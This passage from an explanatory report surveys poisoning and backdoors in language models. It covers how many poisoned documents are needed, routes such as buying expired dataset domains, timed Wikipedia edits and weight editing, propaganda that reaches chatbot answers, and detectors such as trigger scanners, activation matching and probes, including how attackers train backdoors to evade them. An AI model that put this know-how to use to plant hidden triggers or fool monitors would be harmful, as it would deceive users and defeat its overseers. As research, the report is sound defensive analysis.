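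Near the threshold, chance also had a large effect. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seeds, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost the same, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which runs had a reliable backdoor.

Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. In successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. With more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. This fits the least-squares example. A dataset of mostly honest text would have more than enough clean examples.

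A complicated trigger also requires more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports experiments with triggers that work only when every string in a chosen set is present. The sets contained one to ten strings, and the researchers trained on up to 10,000 examples. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the condition well enough even with all 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

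| Backdoor | Stage of training | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to German (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Fine-tuning | 50–90 for 80% success |
| Writes nonsense (0.6–13 billion parameters) | Pretraining | 250 enough, 100 too few |
| Uploads credentials (4-billion-parameter agent) | Fine-tuning | None succeeded below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Requires ten strings together | Fine-tuning | 10,000 too few in most runs |

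The rows differ in model, training method and measure of success, so they can't be used to rank the payloads by difficulty. But they do show that 250 is not a universal threshold. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested also failed to learn the code backdoor, even with up to 100 examples of it in the data. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest poison rate.

Some accounts of the 2025 study left these conditions out. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* says 250 documents can disrupt models regardless of their size. An Oxford summary by two of the co-authors, Davies and Gal, also says the result holds "regardless of model size or training data volume", though it later gives the sizes tested. But Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, limited the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects in models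 of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents*, it adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The claim that 250 documents "corrupt" a model is also misleading if it leaves out the trigger, because the models wrote normally until the trigger appeared. The main tests took place before any post-training, so they don't show that the backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot.

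The largest model in the study was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Vassilev and colleagues' example model, with 520 billion parameters, would need about 11 trillion, or 42 times as many. If 250 poisoned documents were enough for that model too, they would make up about 0.000004% of its training data. Souly and colleagues' results make that more plausible than it seemed before 2025, but their pretraining runs covered about a 40-fold range of dataset sizes, and the results would have to hold over a further 42-fold increase.

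## How does tampered material reach a model, and has it happened?

Souly and colleagues placed their 250 documents directly in the training data. An outside attacker first has to get poisoned documents past the software that collects and filters the text. Other attackers tamper with the model itself instead of the data. These routes give attackers very different amounts of control, which largely determines the kind of attack each route suits.

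| Route | What the attacker controls | Attacks it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | The wording of some pages, but not which pages developers keep | Broad poisoning of one topic; backdoors, if the trigger survives processing |
| Sources listed in a dataset | Content at known addresses, often without the labels | Targeted poisoning and backdoors |
| Contractors and user feedback | A few examples or ratings in a small post-training dataset | Backdoors (contractors); a slant on one topic (feedback) |
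| Insiders and stolen accounts | Data, code or weights | Any attack, including very precise backdoors |
| Downloaded weights | The whole model, before the victim receives it | Backdoors and false facts |

### Buying or editing a dataset's sources

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the images downloads them separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that when the domain name behind an address lapses, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Later downloaders will receive the new image with the old caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of 0.01% of another dataset, COYO-700M.

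The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. An attacker using this method can't write the captions, but can pick addresses whose captions already suit the attack.

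Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia took in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. They expected the real figure to be lower because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks accounts.

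After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so a downloader can reject a swapped image. But this check can also reject harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or compressed. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues recommended taking them in random order, or holding them back until editors had reviewed recent changes.

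### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on one of those pages would end up in training data. They didn't post anything on live sites. They took archived pages, swapped the existing comments for poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The estimate has three parts:

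chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Comments appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages. When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived. Filters then removed most of what was left. Rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the remainder, which makes 5.5% overall. (The paper's introduction gives the final result as 0.15%.)

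The poison had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time, so most of the rejected pages would have been rejected anyway. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the pages did not pass significantly more often.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. ExecutiveGov, a US government-contracting news site, wrongly writes that posting 250 online is enough. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those have no comment section, and an attacker who tried only pages with one would need about 6,300.

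Both figures may be too low, because the 3.4% includes sites that would not let an attacker post. In another count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of about 373,000 pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. Moderators and spam filters would block some of an attacker's comments on those pages, and other companies may filter their data differently.

Advertisements did not work as another way to put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside isolated frames whose contents stay out of the page's text. A few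 slots contained text, but none of it was written by an advertiser.

### What survives training and rewriting

A comment that reaches the dataset may still have no effect on the model. To measure this, Graf and colleagues pretrained language models on web text with a small amount of material favouring one company over a competitor (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). They then showed each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and recorded how often it gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability. A neutral model should score about 50%. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on clean chat and safety data. The results below are for a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

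| Model size (parameters) | Pretrained, clean | Pretrained, poisoned | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Poisoning moved the pretrained models by about 19 points at every size. Fine-tuning removed more than half of this shift in the smallest model and most of it in the largest, where the remaining difference could be chance because the test had only 20 items for each pair of companies. At a hundredth of the poison rate, 0.001%, poisoning moved the largest model from 52.5% to 63.7% before fine-tuning, and from 51.3% to 53.6% after it.

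The poison in these runs was written as chats between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried a format that is harder to filter, plain text without the speaker labels. It shifted the largest pretrained model by 18.2 points, but no shift remained after fine-tuning, which erased the effect of the chats less thoroughly. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and the experiment can't show whether the trend continues at that size.

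Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, and it affected different poisons very differently:

| Poison | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | The trigger and the nonsense | 1.2% |
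| Repeating earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Harmful answers survived paraphrasing 70% of the time, but usually without the trigger that was supposed to produce them. This kind of backdoor depends on an exact string, and a paraphrase tends to drop strings that make no sense. A false or slanted claim can still work after paraphrasing because it depends only on its meaning, which a good paraphrase is supposed to keep.

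If the documents in Souly and colleagues' nonsense attack survived rewriting at the same 1.2% rate, an attacker would need to plant about 21,000 of them for 250 to remain. Rewriting would give this protection only if the developer rewrote everything and discarded the originals. A backdoor triggered by a topic might survive about as well as the claims did, but nobody tested one.

### People and model files

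Post-training datasets are small, so one person can supply a meaningful share of the examples. GPT-3.5-turbo learned a backdoor from fewer than 100 poisoned examples, and a contractor hired to write sample answers could plausibly produce that many. People who only rate answers have less control, because they choose among answers the model has written and honest ratings dilute theirs. A coordinated group of raters might push a model towards a slant on some subject, but it would struggle to teach the model a precise trigger.

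Insiders can change the data, the training code or the finished weights, and an outsider could get the same access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team edited fewer than 10 rarely active neurons, with no retraining, and the resulting agent ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. The attack may not require much expertise, since Microsoft credits an AI coding agent with discovering most of it by itself, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

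Someone who publishes a model for others to download controls all of it. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, fine-tuned an openly available model on ten poisoned examples, and it then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

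The attacker can also anticipate what the victim will do with the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that works only after the user adapts the model with a low-compute method called prompt learning. A buyer who tests the model on arrival is therefore testing it before the backdoor can work. Before adaptation, triggered images set off the payload 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, the attack success rate was close to 99%.

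### Propaganda and hoaxes in chatbot answers

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases concern the Pravda network, a group of automated websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* concludes that the websites' main purpose was probably to spread text automatically, because they are so awkward for people to use. The organisation calls this "LLM grooming", which means mass-producing false stories to influence what language models write.

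NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims in more than 33% of cases, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

Those citations suggest retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and copies what it finds into its prompt. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can stop the problem by blocking the website. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos calls planting false pages for such searches "RAG poisoning" (short for retrieval-augmented generation poisoning). As this report uses the terms, the practice is closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning, although the planted pages may contain only false claims and no instructions.

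The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Exposure to these sources didn't rise as the election approached. These researchers, too, attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

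Estimates of the overall scale are much weaker. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in only two of 30 queries in a test by the German broadcaster NDR. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine per month. It calculated this figure by multiplying survey results, search trends and other estimates, so an error in any of them carries through to the total.

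Some of the articles may well have entered training data too. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that fluent false claims can pass through filtering and rewriting, but nobody has shown that the Pravda network changed a deployed model's weights. Researchers could start by asking the same questions with web search turned off, but a false answer could still have come from something other than the network's articles, since NDR found that 80% of the sources for its German edition were Telegram channels. A convincing test would compare a model trained with the articles to one trained without them, and outsiders don't have the training data to do that.

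Reddit users did something similar as a joke. Members of a group with about 45,000 followers posted that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and in June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search told users that both he and President Trump had. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* reports that the search cited an article on a fake local news site. The Brave browser's AI assistant also repeated the hoax. DuckDuckGo admitted that the hoax had fooled its system and soon announced a fix. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) covers the same group, but a search summary that cites a bad source doesn't show that the underlying model was damaged.

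### Tay, Nightshade and files on public repositories

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an older and less clear case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some of those messages only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat. Microsoft has not published enough detail to show whether the others resulted from changes to Tay's weights.

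Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's co-authors, told IEEE Spectrum that there may not yet be enough incentive to attack training data. He expects the bigger incentives to come from advertising, for example if a company could make the model behind a search engine prefer its brand. Graf and colleagues' experiment with carmakers tested much the same thing.

Other people have openly tried to poison training data. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that make them harder for AI systems to learn from, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began giving website owners links to faulty code to hide in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers would collect the code. Its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems",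 according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Five people reportedly run the project, some of them employees of major AI companies.

Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to the finding about 250 documents, but that finding concerned a backdoor. Faulty code without a trigger competes with all the working code in the dataset, so 250 pages of it would probably achieve nothing. TechRadar points out that companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial models hard to poison. Neither Nightshade nor Poison Fountain has been publicly shown to have changed a deployed model.

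Reports about public model repositories also need careful reading because tampering with a model's code is different from tampering with its weights, a distinction made in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). A downloaded file that runs malicious code when someone opens it is ordinary malware, and the model inside may answer every question normally. Paxton-Fear's model and BadBone had altered weights, but both came from researchers. There seems to be no public evidence that an attacker's altered weights have reached a deployed product through a repository.

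### Why no confirmed backdoor is weak evidence

News coverage up to December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of an attacker's backdoor in a deployed model. Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use its weight-editing technique in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research warrants preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

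The lack of reported cases would be stronger evidence if someone were likely to notice a backdoor and report it. An attacker with a secret trigger can leave it unused for years, and if the payload is a security flaw in generated code, the victim may take it for an ordinary mistake. Outsiders can't inspect closed models. The scanner that The Hacker News describes needs the model's files, so only the company that owns a closed model could run it, and that company might have commercial reasons to keep a discovery quiet.

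Suppose ten deployed models had backdoors and each backdoor had a 5% chance of being discovered and reported. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be about 0.1%. Nobody knows how likely a backdoor is to be discovered, but broad poisoning that ruins a model's general performance must be much more likely to be discovered, because developers measure that performance before release.

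Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. In the other dataset they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. This is decent evidence that bought domains weren't being used to poison those two datasets in 2022, but the search didn't cover tampering by contractors or insiders, or the private data behind commercial models.

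## Can testing and inspection find the tampering?

Testing a model on sample prompts works much better against broad poisoning than against a backdoor, because the sample has to include some activating inputs. Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. The chance that at least one of N random prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N

If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of hitting it. A 95% chance would take about 3 million prompts, and the tester would then have to notice the payload in perhaps one of the 3 million answers. A long random string would appear far less often, so no realistic amount of random testing would find it.

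Now suppose that broad poisoning raises a model's error rate from 10% to 12%, and that the tester has a clean model for comparison. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The usual formula for the number of prompts per model is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives about 3,800 prompts per model, which is a routine test.

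That figure assumes every prompt concerns the poisoned topic. If only 1% do, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.02%, and the same formula gives about 35 million prompts per model. This dilution is how a poisoned medical model could pass its benchmarks. Scoring each topic separately avoids it, but only for topics the tester thought to include. The clean model can also be hard to obtain. An earlier version of the same model might serve instead, though the two versions will also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering.

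### Inspecting the training data

Two well-known methods for finding poisoned training examples, both published in 2018, use the fact that a classifier can reach the same label in different ways. A backdoored traffic-sign classifier recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its shape and digits, but it also gives that label to a stop sign with a sticker because of the sticker. The internal activations for that class therefore tend to form two groups.

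Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues) splits the last hidden layer's activations for all examples of one class into two clusters. A clean class usually splits into clusters of similar size, whereas a poisoned class tends to split into a large one and a small one. The spectral signatures method (Tran, Li and Madry) finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

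The second method should work when the poison adds enough variance to stand out from ordinary differences between the images. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned activation lies d standard deviations from the clean average. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction, where the clean variance is 1. If d is 10 and ε is 5%, the poison adds 4.75 and accounts for most of the variance. If ε is 0.1%, it adds only about 0.1, and some ordinary difference between the images could easily hide it. The poison rate was even lower in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

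Both methods score training examples, so they need the training set. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that an auditor who receives only a finished model doesn't have that data. An attacker who trained the model has no reason to publish it. The methods also rely on sorting examples into a few classes, which doesn't suit pretraining text, where almost any token can come next.

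### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) checks a model for backdoors using some clean images, without the training set. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. Normally the patch has to cover much of the image, but a backdoor allows a far smaller patch to work for the attacker's chosen class. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any class whose patch is unusually small compared with the others.

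The search adjusts pixels in tiny steps and checks one class at a time. Neither method works well for language models, because a token can't change by a small amount and a payload can be almost any text instead of one of ten labels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten this search by making the model reproduce some of its own poisoned training data. Their method is the Microsoft scanner that The Hacker News described, and it has four steps:

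1. They give the model only the opening of a chat, up to the marker where the user's message would start, and let it continue. They do this with 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains memorised training examples, and more of the poisoned ones than the clean ones.
2. They collect the fragments of text that recur most often in the output.
3. They put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The positions in the prompt give little attention to the fragment, the model's next-token predictions become more certain, and its normal answer becomes less likely. They keep the ten best fragments.
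4. They put those ten in front of 24 simple questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, they classify the model as backdoored.

In the main test, where the payload was one hostile sentence repeated, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found five of six models whose payload was insecure code. For one of those five, it returned a phrase that was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger because many of these backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time.

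Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on many of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model learns it, on the theory that poisoned models learn backdoors this way more easily.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
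|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan got these results even though the researchers gave it the payload. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of the models listed (92.3% is 12 out of 13, but only 12 are listed), so the comparison with BAIT is approximate.

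The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Even with a 1% rate, a detector would flag about 100 of 10,000 clean models in a repository, although someone could then test each suggested trigger by hand.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the main payload contained the trigger, and all of those had the same response, which probably made them easy to memorise. For the insecure-code models, the researchers changed the weights on the three signs and counted security flaws in step 4, so this part of the test relied on knowing the payload. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it as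 one defence among several.

### When the poison does not leak

Haselhorst and colleagues tried sampling alone on their own backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter, expressed in any words, and the payload was a quotation from the villain Voldemort. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set off the payload. This was not a full test of the Microsoft scanner, because they used one sampling setting instead of 510. But the result suggests that sampling finds much less when the poison rate is lower and the trigger has no fixed wording.

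Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its internal activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

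score(x) = Σ over layers of ‖activations of clean model on x − activations of suspect on x‖

A high score means that the suspect processes x in a way that the ordinary prompts did not teach the other model to imitate. (A variant that compares only the directions of the activations usually separated the groups better.)

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had not been told about any of the backdoors. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with some other fictional series scored about three. Neither group met the full trigger condition, so a person could work out roughly what the trigger was from the highest-scoring groups without setting it off. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 sampled texts in the same way, the one about Harry Potter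 came second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

The audits covered eight backdoored models in all, and the real triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A defender doesn't have the real triggers, so the scores of neighbouring prompts matter more in practice. Those scores depend on the trigger having a meaning. Two of the models had an arbitrary string as their trigger, which no ordinary prompt resembles. For both, the method still ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which pointed to tampering with their refusals but not to the trigger.

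The audited models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to a trigger. The results also depended heavily on the choice of clean model. With a clean Llama model in place of a Qwen model, the trigger scores for two backdoors fell from roughly 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and few or none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

The method is not designed to detect broad poisoning, where the tampered behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to copy that behaviour during fine-tuning, so the difference disappears. The comparison is therefore most likely to miss the behaviours that are easiest to find by testing.

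### When the defender knows what to look for

A defender may know which behaviour would be dangerous without knowing what triggers it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, made up of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger makes it comply with harmful requests, write negatively about everything, classify harmful messages as safe, or write negatively about one famous person. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model, and cannot be certain that the model has a backdoor.

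Hughes and colleagues tried three searches guided by gradients. The best known, GCG, starts with a short string and repeatedly replaces tokens in it, using the gradient to choose replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A backdoor is only one of many ways to get a harmful answer, and a gradient search does not favor it over the others.

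A simpler method called token look-up did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment shows that a defender could often recognise the trigger once it was on the list, but not that they would know to include it. This is a modest problem for a single-token trigger, because a defender can try the entire vocabulary. Testing 128,000 tokens on 150 prompts each would take about 19 million answers. Testing every two-token trigger the same way would take about 2.5 trillion.

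Recognising the trigger was sometimes hard too. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so the trigger's 97% stood out less. In a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens produced the payload, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

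To tell triggers from jailbreaks, they looked at how the prompt interacts with the model's parameters. They scored how strongly a prompt engages the model's refusal mechanism, then measured how much a small change in the prompt alters the effect of the parameters on that score. The largest such effect is σ₁, and each candidate gets the ratio

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, apparently because they bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the real triggers. The method's description sets the cutoff at 0.70, so the test is worth repeating on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

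Backdoors triggered by a subject were harder to identify. One Llama model had learned to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered its backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A defender might therefore find the general subject by accident but mistake the exact target. Hughes and colleagues concluded that when the trigger was discussion of a famous person, defenders who didn't already suspect that person would not find the backdoor by searching through tokens.

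Another suggested check is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Average scores over four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's, but TruthfulQA scores moved by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests and rose when it was meant to produce negative writing. Measuring these changes requires a matched clean model, which defenders in the benchmark are assumed not to have.

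Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known payload, but they looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They searched for changes to a model's internal activations that would produce the payload without any trigger, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This method identified the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

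### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor that reads internal activations doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. It waits for someone to use it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on models it had backdoored itself. The researchers recorded a model's activations on a pair of contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far the activations lay along it. The resulting probe needed no examples of the trigger, yet it separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that did not with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.)

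A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of normal prompts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A monitor also doesn't help find a dormant backdoor before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testing a model with probes requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester is unlikely to have.

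It is also unclear how far the result extends to other backdoors. The features that detect Gaperon's triggers don't settle this, because Antoun and colleagues already knew the triggers when they selected the features.

A monitor can also be designed to detect the wrong thing. Probes for French missed Gaperon's French backdoor in much of the network. Li and colleagues found that adding a trigger to harmful requests shifted the model's internal activations away from those for the same requests without it, until they resembled those for harmless requests. A monitor that detects signs of a harmful request would therefore be least likely to raise an alarm when the backdoor was active. Hughes and colleagues likewise report that a backdoor's direction inside a model often differs from the direction for the behaviour it produces.

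### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to evade it. Lyu designed detectors for text classifiers, including one that checks for attention heads that focus on the trigger and another that checks for unusual output scores when the classifier reads a long list of candidate triggers. He also designed a training method that strengthens a backdoor by making some attention heads focus on the trigger. The resulting models were hard to distinguish from clean ones on several summary measures of attention.

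Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about activation matching. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, this attacker also penalises any difference from the public clean model on ordinary prompts and near misses.

| Strength of penalty | Payload appears when it should | Payload appears when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group (out of 518) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
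| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. The table supports this conclusion for this one backdoor, but an attacker might accept a payload that appears half the time. At that setting, a person would have had to read to the 31st group to find the clue.

Hughes and colleagues tried a similar penalty on other models. Backdoors for negative writing survived it fairly well in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average attack success rate of about 68%. Backdoors for harmful compliance mostly failed, averaging about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the penalty. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty ruined general abilities as well as the backdoor. These results measure whether the backdoors still worked, not whether any detector missed them.

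### What no detector can do

Experiments like these can go on indefinitely, with each new detector prompting a new attack. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no detector could find. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

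Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, each for testers with a different level of access.

If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the firm can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that computers use to check who sent a message. The backdoored classifier changes its decision only when the input contains a valid signature. Anyone can check a signature with public information, but creating one without the secret key would take an impossibly long time if the signature scheme is secure. The bank therefore can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers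 differ. Even if the bank had examples of applications that the firm had altered, it couldn't create another that triggers the backdoor.

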